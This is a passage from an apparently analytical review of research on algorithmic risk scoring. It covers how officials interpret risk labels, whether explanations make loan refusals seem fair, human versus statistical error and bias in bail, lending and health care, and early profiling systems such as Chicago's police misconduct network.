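The average estimates rose with the risk label, but individual answers ranged from 0% to 50% for "low risk" and from 0% to 90% for "high risk". There were no official figures to check these answers against, because reoffending rates for each label were not available. Some staff seemed unaware of this, since 18 of the 33 who said their local tool reported a percentage worked in states whose tools have no such data.

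Participants' answers for "high" and "very high" are close together for Michael but well apart for the other youth, shown in the last column. Each participant saw only one label for Michael but rated all four for the other youth, and comparing the labels probably led people to spread out their answers. An official deciding a real case sees only one label, as participants did for Michael.

Participants then read that Michael had failed a drug test, and said how likely they would be to send him to an institution. The label had no direct effect on their answers, but their own estimates did. An estimate ten points higher was associated with a likelihood of placement about two points higher. The effect is small, and most participants preferred milder measures such as drug treatment, but what happens to a boy could still depend partly on how his probation officer understands the word "high".

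*The case against categorical risk estimates* objects to labels on similar grounds, noting that there is no consensus on what "high risk" means, although judges prefer labels. But replacing them with numbers doesn't necessarily help. Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* summarises a 2014 experiment with 211 people who had reported for jury duty. They rated a sexual offender with either a low or a high score on a standard risk scale. Some saw the score as a category, some as a comparison with other offenders, and some as the percentage of similar offenders who had reoffended.

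The jurors who saw category labels rated the high scorer as clearly riskier, while those who saw percentages gave both men almost the same rating. The researchers suggest that people expected most sexual offenders to reoffend and dismissed evidence to the contrary. This is a good but limited argument for labels. The ratings were on a six-point scale, so we can't tell whether the labels gave jurors a more accurate idea of the risk or only a stronger impression of it.

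### Changing the format for professionals

Professionals seem less sensitive to format than jurors. *Risk Perception and Risk Communication* (2025) gave 298 US judges, pretrial officers and lawyers either a single probability or a range from 30% to 50%. The format made no difference to their pretrial release decisions, and they interpreted the numbers subjectively or made up their own criteria. *Pretrial risk assessment, risk communication, and racial bias* compared percentages with frequencies such as "1 in 10", and the chance of success with the chance of failure. Neither choice affected the recommendations of 246 court staff. A high risk made them more likely to recommend release with conditions rather than without, but only when the person charged was White.

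Seeing how a score adds up may not change much either. In *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania*, Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues (2016) gave 200 judges, lawyers, probation officers and other court staff summaries of six real cases. Participants estimated each offender's chance of rearrest within three years, then estimated it again after seeing his score on a 14-point scale and the rearrest rate for people with that score. Some saw only the total, some also saw the points for each factor that had counted against the offender, and some saw the full scale.

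The extra detail had no measurable effect on the estimates, although participants clearly preferred it. The score itself changed 45% of the estimates, mostly by a modest amount. In one drug case, the average estimate fell from 64% to 50%, while the actual rearrest rate for that score was 26%. Ruback and colleagues suggest that participants may have trusted their own expertise more or felt that the scale only repeated the summary. They also warn that the study may have been too small to detect an effect of the extra detail. They did not test whether the full breakdown helps an official notice a mistake, such as somebody else's arrest on the record.

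The choice between rank and absolute risk had a much larger effect on doctors. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) asked 51 US oncologists to estimate how long three invented lung cancer patients would live. The doctors then saw a prediction from an imaginary algorithm and estimated again. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within a third of a benchmark.

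| What the prediction gave | Change in share of accurate estimates |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy in months | +27 points |
| Comparison with the doctor's other patients | +2 points |
| Both | +33 points |

The second row is close to a direct test of what a decile leaves out. Learning that a patient had a poor prognosis "in comparison to your entire panel" barely helped doctors estimate how long he would live. But the imaginary algorithm was always right, so doctors could become more accurate just by copying it, and the experiment doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong prediction. The more accurate estimates also didn't change the doctors' decisions about palliative care or end-of-life planning.

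A risk label can also influence judgements it has no bearing on, such as whether someone is telling the truth about the past. *Justice at Risk?* (De Beuf, van Es and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with Belgian and Dutch students and Belgian adults eligible for jury service. Participants read about a man who denied an assault, and some also read that his risk of reoffending was low or high. The risk level did not change the share of guilty verdicts, but participants found his denial more credible if they had read that he was low risk.

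### The case for simple outputs

A busy official can read a colour at a glance, and percentages can confuse patients. *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice* reports that some people with experience of depression, and some of the GPs, thought "low", "medium" and "high" were enough. One said that people "glaze over" when they hear numbers. In the interviews about cancer tools, one GP complained that patients get "very hung up on numbers". *Risk prediction tools for cancer in primary care* cites a study suggesting that GPs may prefer traffic-light colours, with the numbers available if they want them.

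Simple outputs could also make officials more consistent. *Improving Our Risk Communication* argues for standardised risk levels, because even a valid assessment is meaningless if decision-makers misread it. Standardised levels would help only if people interpreted the labels the same way, and McPhee and colleagues' participants did not. Printing the reoffending rate next to each label might fix that, although the jury experiment suggests that some readers would ignore it.

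Other evidence supports showing people numbers. The review of cancer tools reports that, for heart disease, people perceive their risk more accurately when they see numbers than when they see only categories. In *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, women who got no probabilities for a hormone treatment rated its risk higher than women who saw them in a chart, though the two groups' hypothetical decisions did not differ. *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, an interview study of a suicide risk tool, found that 11 clinicians (73%) preferred percentages to labels. More than half also thought the tool had underestimated the risk of one invented patient. They might not have noticed this disagreement if the tool had shown only "high risk".

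A colour with the number one click away seems a reasonable compromise for a clerk with many files to sort. It is less useful to Dana, who can't check "amber" but would have something to check if the bank told her that she scored 0.09, that the threshold was 0.08 and that her file shows a missed payment.

### Whether reasons make a refusal seem fair

A letter with reasons could make Dana feel that the bank treated her fairly, help her understand the decision, or help her discover that it was wrong. If the letter gives a missed payment as the reason and she can repeat this to a friend, she understands that reason. To find the mistake, she must also realise that she never missed a payment. Most experiments have measured how fair a decision seems and how well people think they understand it.

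Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote invented cases in which a computer made a decision against someone, such as refusing a loan or a promotion. They explained the decisions in four styles:

- a feature attribution
- a counterfactual for each input
- the case of a similar past customer
- statistics for people of the same age, sex, income or occupation

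In one online experiment, 325 people each saw either one style of explanation or none. The style made little difference to their ratings, which depended more on the scenario. In another experiment, 65 people read about customers whom four companies had turned down. Each company explained its decision in a different style, and this time the style mattered. Dana gets one letter from one bank, so the first experiment is closer to her situation.

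Binns and colleagues also asked 19 people to think aloud. Several objected to judging someone by what similar people had done. One participant approved of a loan refusal because the bank told the applicant how much more income he needed, and said it was right to "reject him, but give him alternatives". Such advice can draw attention away from a mistake in the record, as with Aisha, the mortgage applicant whose bank had her debt ratio wrong.

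Participants also supplied their own reasons. One assumed that an insurer's rule was to obey all the laws, though the researcher's scenario stated no such rule. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) argues that people judge fairness using such mental models, which are often incomplete or inaccurate. A system could therefore pass formal fairness tests and still seem unfair.

The right to appeal may matter as much as the explanation. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) describes an experiment first published by Yurrita Semperena and colleagues in 2023. In it, 267 people read that a bank had refused a loan to someone called Kim. The researchers varied whether Kim got an explanation, whether an employee reviewed uncertain cases, and whether Kim could appeal. The explanation combined a feature attribution with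 counterfactuals.

People who saw the explanation rated the information Kim received much more highly. Participants rated the procedure more highly when it included a right to appeal. Review by an employee had no detectable effect on ratings of the procedure. However, a later study in the same thesis found that human involvement can make decisions seem fairer, depending partly on who the decision-maker is.

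But even with an appeal, people did not think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for having a voice in the process was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 if Kim could send the same decision-maker more information, and −0.65 if a different person would make a new decision.

The thesis also discusses an earlier experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, in which people given fuller explanations rated the information more highly but questioned how the bank used some of the factors. In Kim's case, the explanation had no such effect. Yurrita Semperena suggests this may be because the researchers had removed gender from the list of factors. If so, an explanation prompts objections only when it mentions an objectionable factor, and a bank that can choose which reasons to give can leave such factors out.

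*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites other research in which explanations narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions, as well as a warning that too much information can overload people. In Kim's study, the explanation seemed to help participants most if they knew little about AI. They may have had the most to learn from it, though they were probably also the least able to judge its quality.

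### Reasons with nothing behind them

Kim's bank is fictional and its explanation did not come from a model, so the ratings can't show whether people prefer true explanations to false ones. Binns and colleagues likewise said they were not testing whether explanations were faithful to a model, and acknowledged the danger that explanations could be "just comforting stories".

A 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues suggests that even an empty reason can work. They had people ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. With a small job, 60% succeeded if they gave no reason, 94% if they said they were in a rush, and 93% if they said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. With a larger job, the empty reason did no better than none (24% each), while the real one succeeded 42% of the time. People seem to have listened more carefully when the favour was bigger.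 A vague letter might therefore satisfy someone reading about Kim but not someone who has just lost a mortgage, though findings from a photocopier queue may not apply to bank decisions.

Made-up information can also improve decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions in an online experiment, with and without AI assistance. Some of the assistance included an explanation of how biased the AI was, and these explanations made decisions fairer, even though the researchers had produced the bias figures with a random number generator. The experiment shows that people respond to a warning about bias, which is encouraging, but a real parole office would first have to measure the bias correctly.

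### Imagined refusals and real ones

The participants in these experiments judged decisions that did not affect them. Yurrita Semperena deliberately used an invented applicant, Kim, because people tend to rate a process as fairer when it decides in their favour. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of an explanation, but it also removes the disappointment a real applicant would feel if refused. Half the participants read that Kim wanted to buy a home and half that Kim wanted a holiday. The higher stakes of buying a home did not change the main fairness ratings, but participants had no personal stake in either version.

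The gap may be smaller for officials, because they read labels like Michael's at work. They would usually know more about a real youth, which might bring their estimates closer together, but they would also have less time. McPhee and colleagues excluded 221 people who failed checks on what they had read, including 123 who failed the question about the risk label. The remaining participants were probably more attentive than a typical official with a full caseload.

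I would trust these studies most on how people understand a format, less on how many offenders people would imprison, and least on how a refused applicant would feel. All six offenders in Ruback and colleagues' cases had gone to state prison, but the share of participants who would have imprisoned them ranged from 28% to 78%. Some of this may be ordinary disagreement between judges.

### Whether people notice a wrong decision

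Almost nobody seems to have tested whether explanations help the people being scored detect wrong decisions. Yurrita's earlier paper, *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), criticises most studies for treating explanations as ends in themselves. It argues for studying them together with the right to contest a decision, and for explaining why an institution built and used the system as well as how the system reached a result. In a preliminary survey for the Kim experiment, 28 of 58 people said they would want to contest the factors or their weights, and 10 would contest the use of AI itself.

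An explanation that seems sound may not answer the question a person cares about. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) uses the example of Jane, a 67-year-old whose bank refuses her a loan for home renovations. She wonders whether her age or her retirement was the reason, and the bank's chatbot gives her a detailed account of the factors. The study examines how lay people judge such explanations. Jane could find the chatbot's answer clear and reasonable and still not know whether she would have got the loan at 47.

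A direct test would give participants the true facts about an applicant and a refusal letter, with half of the refusals resting on a wrong record. The researchers would count how many people object in each group. With invented results for 100 wrong and 100 correct refusals:

| Letter | Objections to wrong refusals | Objections to correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Lists general factors | 80 | 80 |
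| Shows the record the bank used | 60 | 10 |

People who receive the first letter complain more often, and more of the mistakes are caught, but whether someone objects is no guide to whether the refusal was wrong. Among people who receive the second letter, six out of seven objections are justified. Asking people about fairness or understanding would not reveal this difference.

Such a test is fairly easy to run for mistakes in the data, because the researchers know which facts they changed. It is much harder when the record is correct but the model's estimate of the risk is wrong. A default by someone given a 9% chance of defaulting doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. Researchers would need an artificial population whose true risks they had set themselves, like the simulated borrowers in Sudjianto and Burakov's study of refusal reasons. Participants would then be judging invented people,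 so they couldn't use what they know about their own lives.

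## Comparisons of human judgement and statistical scoring for error and bias

The court staff in McPhee and colleagues' experiment took "high risk" to mean anything from 0% to 90%. An institution could stop such differences from affecting decisions by letting the score alone decide. Whether this would reduce wrong or unfair decisions depends on how the model compares with the officials it replaces.

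### The argument for leaving the official out

Personal dislike and fatigue don't affect a model's scores. Applicants with the same inputs get the same score at every branch. An auditor can run the model on a million past cases and count its mistakes, which nobody can do with a loan officer, and the bank can then correct a fault everywhere at once.

California Scientific sold Chicago's police department a neural network for flagging officers at risk of misconduct. In its own statement, *Neural Network Red-Flags Police Officers With Potential For Misconduct*, the company claims that the software "can hold no personal grudges" and that a system run by people "cannot avoid subjectivity and bias on some level". But by the same account, the network learned from 200 officers whom the department had dismissed, its inputs included performance reports, and staff then removed people they considered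 clear anomalies from its list. A supervisor with a grudge could have influenced both the dismissals and the reports, and therefore the data the network used.

Defenders of scoring only need a model that makes fewer or fairer mistakes than officials do. Researchers have studied that comparison for about seventy years.

### Inconsistency and bias

Two officials can disagree about the same file even if neither is prejudiced. Behavioural scientists call this random variation "noise". Mullainathan, an economist who has studied bail decisions, describes courts where different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and where one judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. Bias is error consistently in one direction, such as regularly overestimating the risk of people from one neighbourhood.

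For people who all have the same true risk, the two kinds of error add up in a simple way:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Bias here is the gap between the average estimate and the true risk, and noise is the standard deviation of the estimates. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 7% risk of default. Dana's bank refuses anyone above 8%, so by its own policy it should approve all of them. With invented estimates:

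| Who estimates the risk | Estimates | Bias | Noise | Average squared error | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | 4% from half of them, 10% from the other half | 0 | 3 | 9 | 50 |
| Model | 9% for everyone | 2 | 0 | 4 | 100 |

The model is more accurate on this measure, but it refuses twice as many people. If it had been wrong by the same amount in the other direction, it would have given everyone 5% and approved them all. Treating like cases alike helps these applicants only if the model's estimate falls on the approval side of the threshold.

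Because officers' judgements are noisy, a refused applicant also has a second chance. If one officer turns her down, another has an even chance of approving her, while the model would score her at 9% again. Training is also partly random, as research on predictive multiplicity found, so a retrained network might have approved her. But once the bank has picked a network, that network's errors apply to everyone it scores.

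### Formulas and experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about 20 studies in which both a formula and trained professionals had predicted outcomes such as how students would do in their courses or whether parolees would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the professionals.

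Grove and colleagues (2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. The experts' level of experience didn't change the result, but they did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 56 years of research on mental health professionals and also found a modest advantage for formulas.

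Many of these formulas were short enough to read, so the results support points tables at least as much as neural networks. The results also concern averages, and an individual case may be an exception. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts, correctly in most weeks, that a certain professor will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. Dana's hospital letter, which explains her missed payment, might be a similar fact. But professionals tend to see such exceptions too often, and overrule the formula for reasons that turn out not to matter.

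### Bail decisions and the outcomes nobody sees

American bail hearings provide a much larger test. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and the court later learns whether those released returned. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used more than 750,000 cases from New York City. They trained a model of many decision trees to predict failure to return to court, the only risk that judges were asked to consider under New York law.

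In simulations, the model could have reduced failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear. It could have achieved either gain while jailing fewer Black and Hispanic defendants. The judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed a court date.

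Part of the problem seems to have been noise, the day-to-day variation in a judge's decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues built another model to predict what judges usually do with a given type of defendant. This model left out that variation, and it also chose better than the judges.

These comparisons have a serious gap, because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases 60 whose relatives have come to the hearing, and 6 of them (10%) later miss court. The judge jails the other 40, of whom 12 (30%) would have missed court. A model trained only on the people released would estimate a 10% risk for anyone with this record, although the true figure for all 100 is 18%. The model would appear to perform better than the judge because its data omit the relatives' attendance, which the judge had noticed.

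Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw similar defendants. With invented figures:

| | Released, out of 100 | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge, with the model jailing 10 more | 80 | 11 |

The model picks its 10 people to jail from the 90 the lenient judge released, so their outcomes are known. The result is as many people in jail as under the strict judge, with three fewer failures to appear.

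This method can show whom a lenient judge should have jailed, but it can't test the model's predictions about people whom every judge jails. For the study's largest claims, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records, the same step that fails in the example with the relatives. They still found gains under more pessimistic assumptions, so the gains are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

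Credit data have the same gap, as Sudjianto and Burakov pointed out. To fill it, a lender would have to approve some applicants it expected to default, ideally a random sample. Without such a sample, a bank can show that its model is accurate for the people it accepted, but not for rejected applicants like Dana.

### Automated lending and racial gaps

The clearest evidence that automating lending reduces discrimination comes from loans that carried no credit risk for lenders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) lent to small businesses through private lenders. The government guaranteed every loan in full and set its size as a share of payroll, so lenders mainly had to decide whom to serve first.

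*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) uses data on about 280,000 completed loan applications from firms, which an online marketplace sent to lenders almost at random. The owner's race made no difference to an application's chances with fintechs, which are highly automated online lenders. Black-owned firms whose applications went to a conventional lender were 3.9 percentage points less likely than other firms to get a loan from that lender, and 5.8 points more likely to get no loan anywhere.

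They also followed some small banks that automated their application processing partway through the programme. The share of these banks' loans going to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%. Adjusting for the size of the loan and the location and type of firm reduced the rise to 4.3 points. The rise was larger in places where measures such as racist internet searches suggested more hostility to Black people. This pattern suggests that the banks' staff had not been treating all applicants alike.

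The software in this study checked documents such as payroll records. It did not predict default, so the study supports automating clerical steps but provides little evidence about profiles.

The extent of human bias in lenders' risk assessments is disputed. About 18% of Black mortgage applicants in the United States were refused in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for White applicants. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) compared applicants with similar credit scores, debts, deposits and recommendations from the government's automated underwriting software. The unexplained gap between Black and White applicants shrank to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 in a well-known study from the early 1990s. Part of the remaining gap may reflect risks missing from the data, because lenders that were stricter with White applicants also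 had larger unexplained gaps. The gaps were not clearly smaller at fintech lenders, which might be expected to discriminate less.

In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) analysed nearly all US mortgage applications. They found that racial and ethnic gaps in approval and price narrowed once they accounted for creditworthiness, but remained large enough to matter economically.

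The government software in the study by Bhutta and colleagues is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, yet it approves Black and Hispanic applicants less often because their credit scores tend to be lower. The researchers trace part of that difference to unequal treatment elsewhere, for example at work. A lender could therefore remove every prejudiced loan officer and still refuse Black applicants more often, because the applicants' files already reflect the effects of that treatment.

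The evidence on interest rates is also mixed. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, estimated that Black and Latino borrowers paid over $450 million a year more than other borrowers with equivalent risk. The gap at fintech lenders was about the same as at other lenders for mortgages sold to the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

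Better prediction doesn't benefit everyone equally. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of mortgage default and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) compared a machine-learning model with a widely used credit score and found that young, low-income and minority borrowers gained, because the model performed better on low-quality data. Both results can be right, since the studies used different loans and different baselines.

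### A fully automated lender

The most direct test of the objectivity argument is an audit of a lender with no human in the process. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online platform issued in 2019. The platform's software approved and priced every loan, and could not use race or gender.

Coots and colleagues compared the profit on loans to each group, which should be about the same if interest rates match risk. They couldn't just compare default rates, because these can differ even when a lender applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose a lender correctly approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%, and the approved applicants in one group all have a risk of 4% while those in another all have a risk of 8%. The second group will default twice as often.

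| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Women | 9.1% |
| Men | 8.3% |

Black borrowers and men got relatively cheap loans, and women paid too much for their level of risk. The lender's aim of earning higher returns on riskier loans can't explain this, because Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups and so should have been slightly more profitable.

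The lender kept its own risk score secret, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs. Their model overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. Adding gender and race to the model would correct both errors, but US law forbids lenders from using them. The audit covers only people who got loans, so it can't show whether the lender's software also refused too many women.

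Although software has no personal animosity toward borrowers, this lender's software made errors that varied with gender and race. For Black borrowers, the errors were not in the direction most people would have guessed, which is a good reason to measure such errors instead of making assumptions about them.

Language models differ because they learn from human writing and can reproduce attitudes found in it. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* summarises an experiment by Bowen, Price and colleagues, who gave such models real loan applications and changed only the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants. According to the summary's title, the disparities could be eliminated, which is a reason to test such models before using them.

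*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) told a language model to act as a loan officer of a particular race. With one set of instructions, Black applicants paid 0.21 percentage points more when the imaginary officer was white and 0.11 more when the officer was Black. When the instructions were worded differently, both gaps were 0.03 points or less.

### When the record measures the wrong thing

A test of a model usually counts a prediction as correct if it matches the record of what happened, which can be misleading if the record is skewed.

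Suppose two groups of 10,000 people behave identically, but the police watch one of them more closely:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who offend (10%) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the police detect an offender | 60% | 30% |
| Offenders in the records | 600 | 300 |
| Offending rate according to the records | 6% | 3% |

A model trained on these records consistently rates members of group A as twice as risky, without any intent to discriminate. If the police investigate everyone who scores above 5%, they will investigate all of group A and nobody in group B. Leaving group membership out of the inputs won't help if the inputs include addresses and the two groups live in different areas.

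Testing the model on new records from the same police force would seem to confirm it, because those would again show about 6% and 3%. A larger network or more data would only reproduce the two figures more precisely. The true rate is

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{recorded rate}}{\text{chance of detection}} = \frac{0.06}{0.6} = 0.10$$

for group A, but the records contain only the top of the fraction. A recorded rate of 6% would also fit a group in which 20% offend and the police catch 30% of them. To tell these apart, somebody needs information from outside the records, such as a survey that asks people about offences whether or not the police know of them.

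The score can also make the records more biased. Suppose the police respond to it by moving patrols, and detection rises to 80% in group A and falls to 20% in group B. The next records show 8% and 2%. A model retrained on them rates group A as four times as risky, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

Real police records can be worse than this example, because they may contain offences that never happened. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) describes officers who planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest targets, and commanders who persuaded victims not to report serious crimes. The paper covers 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for unlawful practices. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct were available to the prediction system. This is stronger evidence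 of a risk of contamination than of its effect, because secrecy often prevented the researchers from finding out which data the systems had used.

An official who reads the same skewed records may well be misled in the same way, so the skew alone is not a reason to prefer human judgement. It does undermine the claim that taking the official out of the decision eliminates the bias.

The best-documented case comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that US hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, so a high score benefited the patient. The software, which did not use race, was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it had been trained to predict the cost of their care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

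A study compared scores with actual health using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital. Black patients had to be sicker to qualify for automatic enrolment. At the qualifying score, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

Comparing the software's predictions with actual costs would have revealed almost no racial bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, perhaps because they had more difficulty getting care or less reason to trust doctors. The score therefore understated Black patients' need for care relative to White patients', even though it predicted cost accurately. In a simulation that removed the gap in health between Black and White patients with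 the same score, the Black share of those automatically enrolled rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained models that differed only in what they predicted. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

This case also supports part of the argument for models. The researchers could find the cause because they had the inputs, scores and outcomes, and could show that predicting something else would change the result. Finding a single cause in the judgements of several hundred doctors would be much harder. But software companies rarely give outsiders this much access.

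### What officials do when they can overrule a score

The hospital's doctors had a chance to correct the software's bias, but they corrected little of it and probably didn't know about it. The software showed them every patient who scored above the 55th percentile, with information from the patient's records, and asked them to consider enrolment. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable, if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions.

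Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. When someone phones to report possible neglect or abuse, a call worker decides whether to send the report for investigation. Since 2016, workers there have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score is high enough, investigation is the default, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the case. For a time, a technical fault fed the tool wrong inputs, so some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked what workers had done with the wrong ones.

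Workers noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only around 30% of the others. Among the families that social workers then visited, they opened a case for more than half of those that should have scored higher, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, which are usually the errors worth contesting for a family. They screened in 66% of all cases that the tool marked for default investigation, and still screened in 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Below the top scores, there was no clear sign that they corrected overestimates.

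De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers caught as many errors as they did because they had heard the call and could still see the original records, where the inputs were correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, which won't be true of people hired later. Most clerks who see only an amber square have none of these advantages.

Overrides can also introduce bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Alex Albright on bail in Kentucky, where judges overruled low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This helped widen the racial gap after the state introduced the scores. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the tool had little effect on racial differences. Another study they cite found that Maryland judges tended to discount mistakenly high sentencing recommendations but follow mistakenly low ones for violent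 offences. The call workers did roughly the opposite, so officials in different places may miss different errors.

A judge may overrule a score because she prefers to jail more people, which is a difference in values and not a mistaken prediction. Economists therefore compare her with the algorithm at the same release rate. In one large US city, about nine in ten judges made worse predictions than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the rest made better ones. The average doesn't show that a few judges' discretion is worth keeping, and the court would need years of outcomes to identify them.

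Randomised trials avoid many of these problems, but few have been run. In one trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw the results of a pretrial risk tool, a points table, for some arrested people but not for others. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that seeing the results did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Following the tool automatically would generally have been worse than letting the judge decide without it.

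The Dane County result conflicts with what Kleinberg and colleagues found in New York, but the tools were very different. The New York model was built to beat judges on one measure and could use complicated patterns in a huge amount of data, while Dane County used a short national checklist with fixed recommendations. Evidence that one model could outperform judges doesn't show that the tool a court has bought will.

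*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a more encouraging trial, which randomly varied whether child-protection workers saw a risk score. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when workers had the score. Workers who saw it investigated somewhat more of the low-scoring children and fewer of the high-scoring ones, so they were not simply following the tool. One possible explanation is that the score covered the family's history, which left workers free to concentrate on what the caller had told them. If so, the workers contributed by using information the model didn't have, as in Allegheny County.

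### Which errors a hearing can expose

A hearing works best on errors about one person. Dana can show that an official misread her file or ignored the hospital letter, and she can do much the same when a model has used a wrong fact or lacked an important one, provided somebody has the power to overrule it. Other errors leave no trace in her file:

| Error | What can expose it |
|---|---|
| An official overlooked a document | A hearing |
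| An official was unusually harsh that day | A second official's view of the same file |
| An official is harsher towards one group | Usually only statistics on many decisions |
| A model used a wrong fact | The applicant's check of her own record |
| A model overestimates one group's risk | Outcomes for many members of the group |
| The records exaggerate one group's offences | Group statistics and a measure from outside the records |

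Some human prejudice, too, can be detected only statistically. An official may reveal bias under questioning, but a Black business owner whom a bank refused a PPP loan could not have learned from that one refusal that race had mattered. Howell and colleagues needed thousands of applications to detect the effect of race.

A hearing may be no use at all when the model is biased. Even if every fact in her file was correct, a woman who borrowed from the platform that Coots and colleagues audited would have been charged too high an interest rate. Likewise, an innocent person in group A has no false entry to correct, because the problem is the offences missing from group B's records.

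Detecting an error in a model's risk scores can take many cases. Suppose a model gives a group of borrowers a 9% risk of default when the true risk is 7%. An auditor would need the outcomes of about 650 of them before the gap was twice the typical sampling error, but each borrower has only her own outcome.

The auditor would also need to know who belongs to which group. US mortgage lenders must report applicants' race, which let Bhutta and colleagues measure the gaps in refusals. For personal loans, lenders are generally not allowed to ask, so the platform in the audit had to estimate its customers' race from surnames and addresses, and their gender from first names.

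## Records of profiling systems in use in Chicago and the Netherlands

Journalists, regulators and lawyers have reconstructed how four public profiling systems worked. One scored police officers in Chicago, and three scored people who claimed benefits in the Netherlands. Only the Chicago system was a neural network. The Dutch systems were a points table, a large set of decision trees and a model designed to be readable, so they show which obstacles remain when there are no network weights to interpret.

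### Chicago's network for police misconduct

In July 1994, Chicago's police superintendent announced a computer system called BrainMaker, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shielded from Justice*. The department wanted to use it to pick out officers who needed more supervision, training or counselling. BrainMaker was neural network software from California Scientific. Burke (1995) says in *Predicting Police Misconduct With a Neural Network Program* that it learned by comparing officers the department had discharged with those it had not.

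The Chicago police department's neural network had few examples to learn from. Helmore (1996), in *Neural nets make Chicago blues see red*, reports that some of the roughly 200 former officers in its training data had resigned under investigation before the department could dismiss them. The network then scored 12,500 serving officers and flagged 91. Its inputs included age, race, sex, traffic accidents, lost badges or weapons, and sick leave. California Scientific also lists education and marital status as inputs, and says the department chose the software partly because it could handle missing data.

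About half of the 91 were already in a counselling programme. This overlap shows only that the network's selections often matched the department's earlier judgement. Internal Affairs, the division that ran the system, said it was very pleased with the outcome. Neither account gives the number of the 91 who later committed misconduct.

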